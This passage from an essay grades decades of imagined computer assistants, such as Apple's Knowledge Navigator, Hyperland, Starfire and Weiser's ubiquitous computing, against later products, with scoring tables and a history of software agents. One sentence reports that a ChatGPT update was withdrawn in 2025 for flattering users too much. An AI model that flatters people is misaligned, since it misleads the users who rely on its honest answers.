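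iPhylo's verdict sounds much harsher than the one AppleInsider reached in 2024, when it matched the film against the Siri and iPad of the day and counted 13 hits among 16 details. The two were grading different things. AppleInsider gave separate points for wireless networking, for having no keyboard and for letting the user drag windows by hand, while iPhylo concentrated on two things a researcher would care about. Apple's team had put shared simulations on its list of technologies from the start, so iPhylo's complaint is fair. But a list that leaves out everything easy would be as lopsided as one that is full of it.

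### Off by 18 days?

On October 4, 2011, Apple announced Siri as part of its new iPhone. Rose (2011), in *Apple Predicted Siri 24 Years Ago So Perfectly It's Scary*, calculated that Apple had been off by only 18 days, counting from the film's date of September 16. Rose first dated the film itself to 1987, then to the mid-1990s, then to 1987 again. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From 1987 to 2011* also praised the film, calling it "eerily prescient".

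The figure of 18 days is meaningless because it treats a calendar page that was probably copied in 1987 as a prediction about a day in 2011. It also uses the wrong event, since Siri was already a product before Apple owned it. Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) reports that the startup behind Siri released it as an iPhone app on February 4, 2010, and that news of Apple's purchase of the company came out on April 28. Applied to the app's release, Rose's method would make the film more than 19 months late.

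A fairer verdict is that Apple picked roughly the right year for a talking assistant in this film, but Apple made others. Dubberly lists *HyperCard: 1992* from 1987, and *Project 2000*, *Grey Flannel Navigator*, *High School 2000* and *Healthcare 2008* from 1988. In *Project 2000*, which featured the writers Ray Bradbury and Alvin Toffler, a handheld computer prompts a student during his class talk on volcanoes. Apple also made a comic film in 1987 set in 1997. Cult of Mac's *What Apple eventually got right in its awkward '80s video* describes its talking Mac that searches the news for its owner, its computer glasses and its Apple kiosk next to the pay phones. Gizmodo's *This Goofy Apple Computer Video From 1987 Has Futuristic Gadgets* calls it "clearly meant to be tongue-in-cheek", so grading it strictly would make little sense. Still, within about a year Apple showed people talking to computers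 in 1997, 2000 and 2011, and people remember the film set closest to Siri's launch.

The comparison also makes Siri look more capable than it was. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Siri and the Resurrection of the Semantic Web* (2011) reported that in October 2011 Siri worked with a few of the iPhone's own apps, such as the clock, calendar and messages, and with no apps from other companies. Healy (2011), in *Siri in Practice*, spent a morning trying it. Asked "When is my flu clinic appointment?", Siri found an entry with a much longer title and answered correctly, which Healy called "Pretty good!" But Siri failed completely on one difficult name. Healy noted that many other names are just as tricky, and doubted that people would long put up with mispronouncing their own spouse's name to set up a meeting.

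Phil would have passed that test. He also finds the professor's paper from a vague description, answers questions about it without hearing its title again, makes a caller wait, and goes on working after the professor has left the room. In 2011, the year in which the film is set, Siri could not fully do any of the seven things in the table. Across all products, only the two easiest had arrived by then, the shared video call and the search for a half-remembered paper. Four more arrived between 2018 and 2024, later than the film predicted.

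### Siri's makers knew the film

The resemblance between Phil and Siri is not entirely a coincidence. Tom Gruber, one of Siri's founders, introduced it to a technical audience in a June 2009 keynote, *Siri*. MacRumors' *Siri Acquisition Brings Apple Much Closer to the 'Knowledge Navigator' Concept* reported that Gruber used Apple's film in the keynote and called it a "brilliant piece of vision work". His co-founder Adam Cheyer described Siri as a "do-engine" and a "knowledge navigator" in Brandeis University's *Serious About Siri*.

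Apple presented an idea in 1987, and in 2010 it bought a company whose founders were using that idea to explain their product. The match is therefore less surprising than it would be if the founders had never seen the film.

How much the film shaped Siri is harder to judge. A speaker may show a famous film because it helps an audience follow, and Siri also had other origins. Cheyer built his first prototype at the research institute SRI International years before the company Siri existed, and from 2003 the work continued in a large artificial-intelligence project funded by the US Defense Department. The film probably gave Siri's founders a picture of what they wanted and a quick way to describe it, but nothing suggests that it affected when they finished.

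Siri was also more like Phil before Apple bought it. In *Big Think Small Screen*, Gruber (2010) played a recording from January 2010, a week before the app came out, in which he asked Siri for a romantic Italian restaurant near his office and for a table for two at another restaurant. Siri also found a cinema showing *Avatar* in 3-D and offered him tickets. When he asked what was on at the weekend and then added only "How about San Francisco?", Siri interpreted this as a question about events there. When he said "Take me drunk I'm home", Siri offered to send a taxi.

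MacRumors' *A Look at the History of Siri* (2013) says that the original Siri connected to 42 web services and that Apple dropped many of them when it built Siri into the iPhone. The Computer History Museum also says Apple built only part of a general-purpose engine for doing things.

### From Siri to Siri AI

The gap closed slowly for more than a decade. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) describes its writer's 2018 test of Apple's version of Siri on the requests from the original Siri demonstration. Siri always had trouble with the words "near my office", and little changed over the next eight years.

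In June 2024 Apple promised that Siri would use its owner's personal context and act inside apps. AppleInsider thought this might nearly complete the Knowledge Navigator, but noted that Siri still could not work while its owner was away. The first update that autumn was modest. Tom's Guide's *I just tested new Siri vs Old Siri* reports that the new Siri kept listening after its first answer and accepted typed requests.

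Apple delayed the larger features. On March 7, 2025, it told the blogger John Gruber that they were "going to take us longer than we thought", according to TidBITS's *Apple Delays "More Personalized" Siri* (2025). Apple had already been advertising them, and it later settled a class-action lawsuit over the marketing, according to Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?*, a scathing opinion piece. In June 2026, Mike Rockwell, who had taken charge of Siri, explained the delay to journalists by saying that Apple had rebuilt Siri from the ground up, Christoffel reports in *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (2026). The new version, Siri AI, runs on models from Google's Gemini family.

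Early testers found that the new Siri had improved. Pixel Envy reported that it handled "near my office" flawlessly. A Cult of Mac writer repeated Apple's three biggest keynote demonstrations with their own data, and Siri did as well as it had on stage in nearly every test. Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better?* describes an exchange that the old version would have failed. The tester turned on a 7:30 alarm, asked what other alarms were set around that time, and then told Siri to turn those on too, without repeating the times. The article also says that a couple of the headline features still "fall flat".

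Apple released Siri AI on September 14, 2026, two years after promising it. That week the technology writer David Pogue, who had used the test version all summer, tried 125 requests on the released version. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) quotes him calling it "a life changer" and saying it could replace most Google searches. Jason Snell of Six Colors agreed that Siri AI "really works". He reported surprising successes and a few failures, mostly where Siri lacked connections to apps such as Apple's own Health. Pogue chose the requests himself, so the test shows the range of requests Siri can now handle but not how often it would fail for a typical owner.

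Both Snell and Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, say that years of disappointment taught them not to rely on Siri. Snell is so used to doing without it that he struggles to remember to use the new version. Better software will not raise a reach grade quickly if the people most likely to use it have stopped asking Siri for help.

Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, finds Apple's models weaker than its competitors' and would still use ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question. He is more impressed that Siri is built into the phone, has access to the owner's information and can work with the apps people already use. Phil had the same advantages, which is partly why the professor never has to tell Phil who anyone is.

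Viticci also writes that Siri AI has very little in common with products that carry out long tasks. The professor gives his assistant such a task in his last request, when he asks it to find out about a meeting with Tom while the professor is at lunch. In 2026 an iPhone owner who wants that done has to use another company's agent, and Meta's Muse would still wait for the owner's approval before emailing Tom.

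## Speech, faces and computers built into the room

Phil has a face and a voice in *Knowledge Navigator* mainly because a film of a professor silently pointing at a screen would have been dull. Other storytellers disagreed about what users of such software should see and hear. Douglas Adams put a person on the screen. Ray Kurzweil expected people to talk to their computers and mostly stop typing. Mark Weiser wanted computers to vanish into walls, clocks and furniture.

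### A person on the screen

In *Hyperland*, Tom Baker introduces himself to the dreaming Adams as his agent, able to fetch any digital information in the world. *Episode Twenty Three* (2014) of the newsletter Things That Caught My Attention, which goes through the film scene by scene, describes a control panel on which Adams can change the agent's manner, clothes and species. Adams starts by asking Baker to "stop being so obsequious". He can interrupt Baker, go off on a tangent and come back, and while he looks at one thing Baker lines up others he might like. The software also crashes, and promises that the next version will be more reliable.

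According to Adams's official website, the virtual reality scene in *Hyperland* is set in 2005. The table uses that year for the whole dream, so it treats Adams as having allowed 15 years. The reach grades are for Britain and, like most in this section, are estimates.

| Claim | Difficulty | First product to do it in full | Capability | Reach | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation that survives interruption | 4 | ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, 2024 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
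| A human figure who acts as guide | 3 | HeyGen's interactive avatars, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 2.3 |
| A manner that the user can adjust | 3 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Related material lined up without a request | 3 | Google's feed of recommended articles, 2017 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

Everything Adams showed now exists, but it came 12 to 19 years late. The joke about obsequiousness is still the most relevant part. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much.

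Few people adopted the human figure, and the newsletter suggests why. By 2014 the virtual assistants it described were at airports, telling passengers what to do with their liquids, while billions of people typed questions into Google. Baker is also so eager to explain things that Adams hardly gets to speak. A search box that suggests the rest of a query guesses what the user wants in much the same way, but it is easier to ignore than a person who is talking.

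### Talking instead of typing

Kurzweil had worked in speech recognition, and Nuance, which sells the Dragon dictation software, grew out of the first major company he founded. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he predicted that by 2009 people would dictate most text, using software far more accurate than human transcribers. By then, he expected, spoken requests would be "ubiquitous" for simple purchases and inquiries, often with an animated character, so that buying something would feel like a video call with a simulated person. He predicted that by 2019 people would interact with computers mostly through gestures and spoken conversation.

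These are claims about what most people do, so a low reach grade counts against Kurzweil in a way that it doesn't against Adams.

| Claim | Date shown | Difficulty | First product to do it in full | Capability | Reach | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | 2009 | 3 | iPhone, 2007 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| People dictate most text | 2009 | 4 | Dragon NaturallySpeaking, 1997 | 2 | 0 | |
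| Dictation far more accurate than human transcribers | 2009 | 4 | None yet | 1 | 1 | over 2.7 |
| Spoken inquiries and simple purchases | 2009 | 3 | The original Siri app, 2010 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| A simulated person handles the purchase | 2009 | 4 | HeyGen's interactive avatars, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Most interaction is by gesture and speech | 2019 | 3 | iPhone with Siri, 2011 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

Kurzweil predicted that most text would be dictated. Software that took continuous dictation was already on sale when he wrote, so he was forecasting a change of habit, and the change didn't happen. In his 2010 review, he marked the prediction "partially correct" but conceded that dictation did not produce the majority of text. He argued that small phones created a demand for dictation because they lacked easy keyboards, and pointed to a Dragon app that had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009.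 The argument was reasonable, but people learned to type on touchscreens instead.

He marked the prediction about keyboards as simply correct, counting music players, cameras and game consoles as portable computers. Phones alone would justify that mark. But the keyboard had only moved onto the screen, and a caption in the same essay praises the iPad because its touchscreen can turn into "various types of keyboards".

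Future and Cosmos (2019), a blog that reviewed the 2019 predictions, called the one about gestures and speech partially correct if swiping a phone counts as a gesture. Swiping surely counts, since most people now use a computer by swiping and tapping. Speech is a much smaller part of computer use, which is why the reach grade is 1.

### Why people kept typing

For years, the obvious answer was that speech recognition didn't work well enough. Engineers measure it by word error rate, which counts the words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. A standard test uses recorded telephone conversations between strangers. In 2011, Microsoft researchers used a neural network to cut the error rate on these recordings from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. In 2016, another Microsoft team reached 5.9 percent, about the same as professional transcribers. At that rate, a 20-word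 message would contain about one mistake, compared with about four at the 2011 rate of 18.5 percent.

The main improvement therefore came after Kurzweil's date of 2009, and "far more accurate" than a human is still too strong for ordinary conversation. Averages also hide differences between groups of speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from five large companies and found an average error rate of 35 percent for Black American speakers and 19 percent for white ones.

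Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because people kept typing after speech recognition became more accurate. Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016) found that people entered English phrases on a phone about three times as fast by speaking as by typing with their thumbs, and left fewer mistakes. But the participants were copying phrases they had been given, and most writing also involves deciding what to say. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in *The Limits of Speech Recognition* (2000) that speaking draws on the same mental resources as solving a problem, while moving the hands leaves more of those resources free. If he is right, dictation suits people who already know what they want to say.

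People are also reluctant to talk to computers when others can hear. Moorthy and Vu (2015) found in a survey that people preferred to use a phone's voice assistant in private, and were more careful with personal information in public. In an open-plan office, for example, someone dictating a complaint about a colleague might be overheard. The films avoid this problem because their heroes are either alone or with people who don't mind.

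Speech worked well when people's hands were busy and the request was short. Ammari, Kaye and colleagues (2019), in *Music, Search, and IoT*, examined 193,665 commands to 82 Alexa devices and 65,499 to 88 Google Home devices. People mostly played music, looked things up and controlled lights and other household equipment. The sample is small and includes only households that agreed to share their logs, but the results fit what the speakers were good at. Playing the wrong song wastes a few seconds, which may matter less than a wrong word in a letter to a landlord.

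Many people use voice, but for little of what they do with computers. A 2022 survey by NPR and Edison Research found that 62 percent of American adults used a voice assistant on some device. In Edison's yearly surveys from 2021 to 2024, between 33 and 36 percent of Americans aged 12 and over owned a smart speaker, which suggests that the market had stopped growing. Apple said in 2024 that Siri received 1.5 billion requests a day. These figures all predate Siri AI, which may increase use.

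Chatbots then made the keyboard more important. ChatGPT began as a text box, and its users got used to typing. Its iPhone app took dictation from May 2023 but could not hold a spoken conversation until that September. Reading is also quicker than listening, because people read silently at roughly 240 words a minute and speak at about 150. People who want a long answer, a table or a piece of code therefore have good reason to use a screen, even when the software understands every spoken word.

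### Computers built into the room

Weiser thought the argument about faces and voices overlooked the main problem, which was that a person still had to attend to a single box. For that reason, *The Computer for the 21st Century* called laptops and "knowledge navigators" only a transitional step. His model was the electric motor. A factory once had one large engine driving all its machines, but by 1991 a typical car contained 22 motors that its driver never thought about. He wanted hundreds of computers in every room, from inch-wide "tabs" to wall-sized boards, and expected this to become the main way people used computers within 20 years.

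Mark Weiser illustrated his idea with the morning of a woman named Sal. Her alarm clock, which knows only the words "yes" and "no", notices her restless rolling, asks "Coffee?" and hears her mumbled answer. A missing instruction manual beeps from behind some boxes in her garage. Her car warns her of a traffic jam and points out a new place to buy coffee. At work she can't remember a woman named Mary, so she searches for recent meetings with more than six people who were new to her and finds the name.

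Hewlett-Packard made a film with a similar idea, "Cool Town", in 2000. According to HP Museum, the eight-minute film shows nearly everything connected to the web, with scenes about car maintenance, a business presentation, education and emergency medicine. An HP manager told eWeek that such services "should be like utilities", as dependable as water or electricity. The eWeek article, "laying aside privacy and compatibility concerns", gave the hypothetical example of a paramedic who immediately has an unconscious patient's medical history.

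Google tried to hide the computer in a pair of glasses. In its April 2012 film, a man walks through New York while directions and messages float in front of him, and he ends the day by showing a friend the sunset on a video call. Google said the film showed what the technology "might enable you to do", according to iClarified's *Google Unveils Project to Create Google Glasses [Video]* (2012).

The table dates Sal's story to 2011, using Weiser's 20 years. The two films are undated.

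| Story | Claim | Difficulty | First product to do it in full | Capability | Reach | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sal, 1991 | A clock senses waking and offers coffee | 2 | None yet | 1 | 0 | over 1.8 |
| Sal, 1991 | Lost objects beep when called | 3 | Tile trackers, 2014 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Sal, 1991 | Family and colleagues can see each other's whereabouts | 2 | Google Latitude, 2009 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
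| Sal, 1991 | Traffic warnings and nearby coffee for drivers | 2 | Google Maps Navigation, 2009 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Sal, 1991 | Finding a forgotten person by describing the meeting | 3 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Sal, 1991 | Hundreds of linked computers in a room as the main way to use them | 4 | None yet | 1 | 0 | over 1.8 |
| Cooltown, 2000 | Car maintenance handled over the web | 2 | OnStar's emailed diagnostics, 2005 | 2 | 1 | |
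| Cooltown, 2000 | A paramedic at once has a stranger's records | 3 | None yet | 1 | 1 | |
| Google's glasses, 2012 | Directions and messages in the wearer's view | 3 | Meta Ray-Ban Display, 2025 | 2 | 0 | |
| Google's glasses, 2012 | A video call that shows what the wearer sees | 2 | Ray-Ban Meta, 2024 | 2 | 0 | |

Sal's story scores 83 percent for capability and 33 percent for reach. Two of her conveniences arrived on time, both on a phone. Weiser had written that a "pad" that people must carry from place to place "is a failure", because he wanted screens to lie around like scrap paper, belonging to nobody. People instead bought one expensive screen each and took it everywhere. He was right that cheap processors would disappear into cars, ovens and thermostats. But he was wrong that this would be the main way people used computers, and that prediction scores zero for reach.

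Weiser did see where the trouble would come from. He expected cheap processors and good flat screens by 2000 but thought that software and networks were "more problematic", since no system could then handle devices that came and went or a program that moved from one screen to another. In the coffee request, recognizing two words was never hard, but the clock also has to sense that Sal is waking and pass her answer to a coffee machine that another company probably made. Apple, Amazon, Google and others did not release Matter, a common standard for household devices, until 2022. A determined hobbyist can now build Sal's morning setup from parts, so the clock gets a 1.

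Weiser and his colleagues at Xerox's research center also used early versions of the technology they forecast. Doors opened for people wearing the right badge, and phone calls were forwarded to whichever room a person was in. This worked in one building, where the owner controlled all the equipment and the staff had agreed to wear badges. Cooltown's paramedic needs the same cooperation from every hospital and patient in the country, so the concerns that eWeek set aside were most of the problem. Since 2014, iPhones have been able to show a medical card on the locked screen, but only if the owner has filled it in.

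The glasses ran into difficulty much sooner. PhoneArena's *Project Glass augmented reality video is not merely a concept* reports that after releasing the film, Google admitted it was too early to say what the features would be, and its product lead then said he hoped to deliver the ones shown. Trials with members of the public began in April 2013, according to *Google Glass*, an account by X, the laboratory that built the device. The team had wanted the device to be beautiful because it thought nobody would wear it otherwise. *Visionary or cross-eyed*, from Harvard's D3, reports that Google had stopped selling Glass by early 2015, less than three years after announcing it. Ten years later Meta put a small display in one lens of an ordinary-looking pair of glasses, which lets the wearer do most of what the man in the film does, though few people own a pair.

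### Did restraint help?

Of these stories, Sun's *Starfire* comes closest to an experiment, because its makers set out to avoid the excesses of earlier films. Bruce Tognazzini, who led the project, allowed only what a real computer could do by November 16, 2004, the day the story takes place. The hardware had to exist already, at least in a laboratory. Tognazzini (1994) reports that his team built and tested most of the interactions separately before filming them.

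Tognazzini also explains in his paper why so many imagined computers talk. A shot of an actor using her hands or a stylus on a screen needed animation that matched her movements, and cost ten times as much as a shot of her speaking to the computer. Doris Mitsch, who wrote *Knowledge Navigator*, told him that Apple's film relied so heavily on flawless speech in order to save money. Julie, the heroine of his own film, could have told her computer to "whip me up a hot presentation by 4:00" and gone to lunch, which would have saved tens of thousands of dollars. He paid for the animation, but moved several scenes to the upright part of her screen, where she could use a mouse, which was cheaper to film.

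| Claim | Difficulty | First product to do it in full | Capability | Reach | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a loan document on screen | 2 | DocuSign, 2005 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Life-size video calls with a shared document | 2 | Cisco TelePresence, 2006 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Finger gestures on a touch screen | 3 | iPhone, 2007 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Spoken commands, with a key word when others are present | 3 | Amazon Echo, 2014 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
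| An agent finds an article and its follow-up in under a minute | 3 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2023 | 2 | 1 | 2.9 |
| The agent agrees to pay for the article | 3 | None yet | 1 | 0 | over 3.2 |
| A curved touch display the size of a desk | 3 | None yet | 1 | 0 | over 3.2 |

*Starfire* scores 86 percent for capability and 50 percent for reach, against 93 and 43 for *Knowledge Navigator*. Each difference comes from a single point, which is too small to be meaningful. Restraint doesn't seem to have improved its timing either. None of the seven things it predicted had arrived by November 2004, and the median one was ten years late, compared with seven for Apple's film, though Tognazzini had allowed much less time for his predictions to come true than Apple had.

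The details in the table are more favorable to Tognazzini. Three of the seven arrived within three years of his date, and engineers in 1994 could see how to build all three. AskTog's *Starfire*, the annotated script on his website, includes a scene, cut from the film, in which an executive "pinches" his workspace to shrink it, 13 years before the iPhone. The spoken commands and the search agent took longer because they needed software that could handle ordinary language. The rule about laboratories didn't prevent this error, because speech recognition also worked in laboratories, and the team assumed it would be fairly mature by 2004.

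They were more careful about what the software would understand. They did not expect a computer to know whether Julie was talking to it or to a colleague, so when she has company she must begin with a command word. Owners of smart speakers do much the same when they say "Alexa". The film also shows the computer misunderstanding its user, which hardly any other film of the kind does. When Julie is alone and rehearses her talk aloud, the computer takes it for an instruction and displays "VERBAL COMMAND NOT RECOGNIZED".

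Some cautious predictions were also wrong. Tognazzini wrote that skilled humanlike agents "may not be approachable for 100 years", but a good one arrived in 30. He thought building Apple's seamless folding screen would "border on the impossible", but a company was selling one 24 years later. He also mocked an AT&T film in which a videophone translated a caller's words and redrew the lips to match. Software has done both to recorded video since 2023. Judging by what laboratories can already do is a good way to avoid promising things too soon, but it gives little warning of new methods, such as neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text.

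### The characters come back

In *Starfire*, a voice like that of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, asks Julie whether she has taken her cold medicine, but it is her husband playing a joke. AskTog's notes call software agents "as dumb as posts" and likely to stay that way for "a long, long time". That prediction held for the following decade. Microsoft added Clippy, an animated paperclip, to Office 97, but it annoyed many people and Microsoft dropped it ten years later.

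McDonnell and Mutlu suggest that such characters disappoint because people expect software that looks and speaks like a person to converse like one. For most of the period it couldn't. McDonnell and Mutlu also describe an experiment in which people chose items to save after an imaginary crash landing, and preferred a cartoonish adviser to a photorealistic one. The realistic face was rated unattractive, so the preference may have had little to do with realism. Their broader evidence that people respond better to agents with bodies comes mostly from comparing robots with characters on screens, so it is weak evidence on whether an assistant on a phone needs a face.

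By 2026 software could hold a conversation, and companies brought the characters back without human faces. Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an animated blob named Mico in October 2025. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes OpenAI's dots as colorful, fuzzy creatures that their owners can name. People can talk or type to a dot, and can reach the same one through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams without explaining everything again. In those apps, the name shows the owner which agent is writing. Adams also presented his agent as a character, but a human one played by a famous actor.

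## Assistants that run errands

The stories also promised that people could hand their chores to software. New Scientist's *Software's special agents* (1994) opens with an office worker who goes on holiday in less than a week and hasn't booked a flight or a room. The article describes a helper that would search travel agencies' computers, taking into account that its owner prefers walking to lying in the sun, and send video of a choice of hotels to a computer or television.

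### The digital butler

Nicholas Negroponte gave this kind of software its most popular image when he compared it to a butler. In a passage in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet, he wrote that such a program needs information about both a subject and its owner's relation to that subject. A program that can list every flight to Lisbon is more useful if it also takes into account that its owner hates getting up at four in the morning. Negroponte thought such agents were already "buildable" and that people wanted to delegate more and operate their computers less.

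In *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte predicted that agents would become "the dominant means by which computers and people talk with one another". According to the excerpts at Elon University, he thought a collection of programs and appliances was more likely than one all-knowing agent. Each would be "pretty good at one thing" and very good at communicating with the rest.

Bill Gates imagined a more practical assistant in *The Road Ahead*, where he defined an agent as "a filter that has taken on a personality and seems to show initiative", according to Elon University. He wanted "softer software" that would learn its owner's needs much as a human assistant does. Some of this software would keep advertising out of people's email. An agent would keep searching for an item, such as a 1990 Nissan Maxima to strip for parts, until its owner called off the search. It would also build a profile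 of its owner's tastes and use it to prepare surprises.

Nearly all of these agents fetch information. Gates wrote of a personal agent "who will represent you", but he compared it to an assistant sent to look over the inventory, which does not include buying anything. His claims were therefore easier to fulfill than Negroponte's, and most came true earlier.

Twenty-five years after *The Road Ahead*, Gates said he had been "probably too optimistic" about agents, according to Thurrott's *Bill Gates Looks Back on "The Road Ahead"*. In his 2023 essay *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, he repeated the forecast and said it would come true within five years, by 2028. In 2025, GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* described his original vision as only then starting to unfold.

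### How Maes's agents learned

Neither book explained in any detail how software would learn enough about its owner to be useful. Pattie Maes, who ran a research group on software agents at Negroponte's Media Lab, had a method and working prototypes. Her 1994 paper, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, argued against relying only on direct manipulation, in which a person carries out each step by pointing at objects on a screen. In a passage quoted by Elon University, she wrote that direct manipulation requires the user to start every task and monitor every event, and she thought this would have to change if untrained people were to use the networks of the future.

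Most of the technical detail is in two papers she wrote with Robyn Kozierok. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok 1993) rejected two existing ways to give an agent its knowledge. Users could write rules, but they had to notice when a rule would help, state it exactly and keep it up to date. Engineers could supply the knowledge, but they would have to start again for each new program, and the result would not adapt to one person's changing habits. Maes and Kozierok wanted the agent to learn by watching the user. They expected this to work when a user often repeats the same actions and different users act differently.

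Their agent worked in five steps:

1. It recorded each situation together with what the user did. For an email, the situation included the sender, the recipients and the keywords in the subject line. For a meeting, it had 32 features, such as conflicting appointments.
2. When something new arrived, it measured how far the new situation was from each one in its memory. Features that had gone with particular actions in the past counted for more.
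3. It took the five closest cases and predicted the action they best supported, giving more weight to closer cases.
4. It calculated how confident it was in that prediction.
5. It compared its confidence with two thresholds set by the user. Above the "tell-me" threshold it offered a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking and added the action to a report for the user.

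The confidence formula is simple enough to work by hand:

Confidence = (1 − (d₁ ÷ n₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) ÷ 5

Here n₁ is the number of the five closest cases that support the prediction, d₁ is the distance to the closest supporting case, and d₂ is the distance to the closest case with a different action. The value of n₂ is 1 if any case with a different action is near enough to count. If the agent has no such case in its memory, the first bracket is 1.

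Suppose an experienced agent receives an invitation to a budget meeting. The user accepted four of the five most similar past invitations, the closest at a distance of 2, and declined one at a distance of 4. The agent's confidence in accepting is (1 − 0.5 ÷ 4) × 5 ÷ 5, or about 0.88. An agent in its first week might have only one acceptance at a distance of 2 and one refusal at 4, so its confidence would be (1 − 2 ÷ 4) × 2 ÷ 5, or 0.2. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the experienced agent would accept the meeting by itself and the new one would make no suggestion.

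Users could set different thresholds for different actions, so they could require more certainty before the agent did something hard to undo. The agent could explain a suggestion by pointing to similar cases. If a suggestion was wrong, the agent asked whether it had misjudged the importance of a person or topic, and adjusted its ratings. Users could also train it on purpose, for instance by dragging a made-up message from one sender into a folder.

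The scheduling results come from *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992). Kozierok and Maes invented a professor, her director and six students, gave each one habits and preferences, and wrote several months of meeting requests with the replies such people would give. Seven agents then tried to predict the replies. Their first five guesses were roughly random. After that, wrong predictions became much rarer, and the agents' confidence rose in correct predictions and stayed low in wrong ones. The agents twice had to find a time for the whole group, and both times they found one everyone could accept. The second time was inconvenient for two people, but a check by hand found nothing better.

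For mail, Maes and Kozierok reported only that the agent learned to sort messages into the user's folders and mark those that needed a reply or follow-up, without giving a success rate. Both tests used simulated users, who probably behaved more regularly than real people. Maes and Kozierok acknowledged this when they predicted that the agent would take longer to learn real users' habits. The results show that the method could recover habits the researchers had put into the data, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would work in an ordinary office.

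In remarks from 1995 collected by Elon University, Maes said that agents "will always make mistakes", but that anyone who delegates to a person also gives up some accuracy. She thought people would accept agents more easily if trust grew gradually, which the two thresholds were meant to allow.

### Shneiderman's objection

Ben Shneiderman, who doubted the value of dictation, also objected more broadly to software that acts for people. He and Maes debated it at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman wanted tools whose effects people could see at once, predict and reverse. He argued that people who feel in control are willing to take responsibility for what they do.

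Shneiderman's best example was a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland's juvenile justice system, which plotted each one's age against the days they had waited for a decision on treatment. The limit was 25 days, and the chart made it obvious that many had waited longer. It also contained odd lines that looked like a bug. Clicking on them revealed a batch of drug arrests from a single day, which the department had handled together. He said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate such a pattern, though a person could spot it in a tenth of a second.

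Shneiderman also said that words such as "intelligent" led designers to neglect the interface, and that presenting software as a person deceived users and weakened their sense of responsibility. When a colleague of Maes used his autofocus camera to photograph the second debate, most of the pictures were blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the center of the frame. Shneiderman concluded that "agents don't always do what we expect them to do" and that people need some knowledge to use them well.

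Maes replied that many tasks are not worth learning, however good the tools. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, "I still wouldn't fix it", she said. She would tell a mechanic what she wanted and give up control of the details. She also thought Shneiderman was describing trained professionals with well-organized data, while her users had to deal with an unorganized web that changed daily. She chose tasks in which a mistake, such as a wrong web page, would be a small nuisance, and she had no plans to put agents in cockpits.

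Maes and Shneiderman ended closer in their views than they began. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible, and that users must be able to understand them and take back control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt freely "below the table", as a car engine does, as long as the part the user touched stayed predictable.

For about 25 years, Shneiderman's view better matched what people used. Travel websites, for example, let people arrange their own holidays. Expedia opened in 1996, and Kayak, a later search site, gave travelers sliders for departure times, much like those Shneiderman had used to filter films in the debate. Most of the world then learned to point, swipe and pinch on smartphones.

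Over the same years, Maes was right about software that worked in the background. In 1995, MIT News described two early services from her group, one for music and one for web pages, that made recommendations by finding people with similar tastes. Online shops and video services made that approach common. Spam filters learned from the messages people threw away. Few users thought of any of this as an agent, so both sides of the debate could claim it as support.

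Since 2023 her larger claim has become more convincing. People can now describe an errand in a sentence and leave software to work out the steps, so Shneiderman's remark that conversation in ordinary language had "not been a success" is much less true in 2026 than it was in 1997. But his principles still apply. Companies that sell agents now spend much of their effort on showing owners what the software is doing and asking permission before it does anything serious.

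### Why errands had to wait

Maes and Kozierok's papers help explain the delay. Their agents could act because the team had written the mail and calendar programs from scratch and built in ways for the agents to operate them. Most commercial software offered agents no such access. Even the original Siri's 42 web services covered only a few of the places where people run errands.

The other obstacle was a lack of repetition. An agent that learns by watching its user can file messages from a mailing list after seeing many examples, but it is nearly useless for booking holidays, which people do once or twice a year and never in quite the same way.

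Large language models removed that second obstacle because they had learned from written accounts of how people do things. In 2022 ChatGPT could explain how to plan a walking holiday for someone it had never observed. The work that followed was mostly connecting such models to the outside world. Liu and colleagues credit tool calling and the ability to read screens with making action possible, and memory and the ability to run in the background with making it personal.

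In tool calling, a program gives the model a list of tools it can use, such as one that searches a calendar or sends a message. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details to fill in. The program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then either calls another tool or ends the task. OpenAI offered tool calling to programmers in June 2023. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so that a service could build one connection and offer it to many agents.

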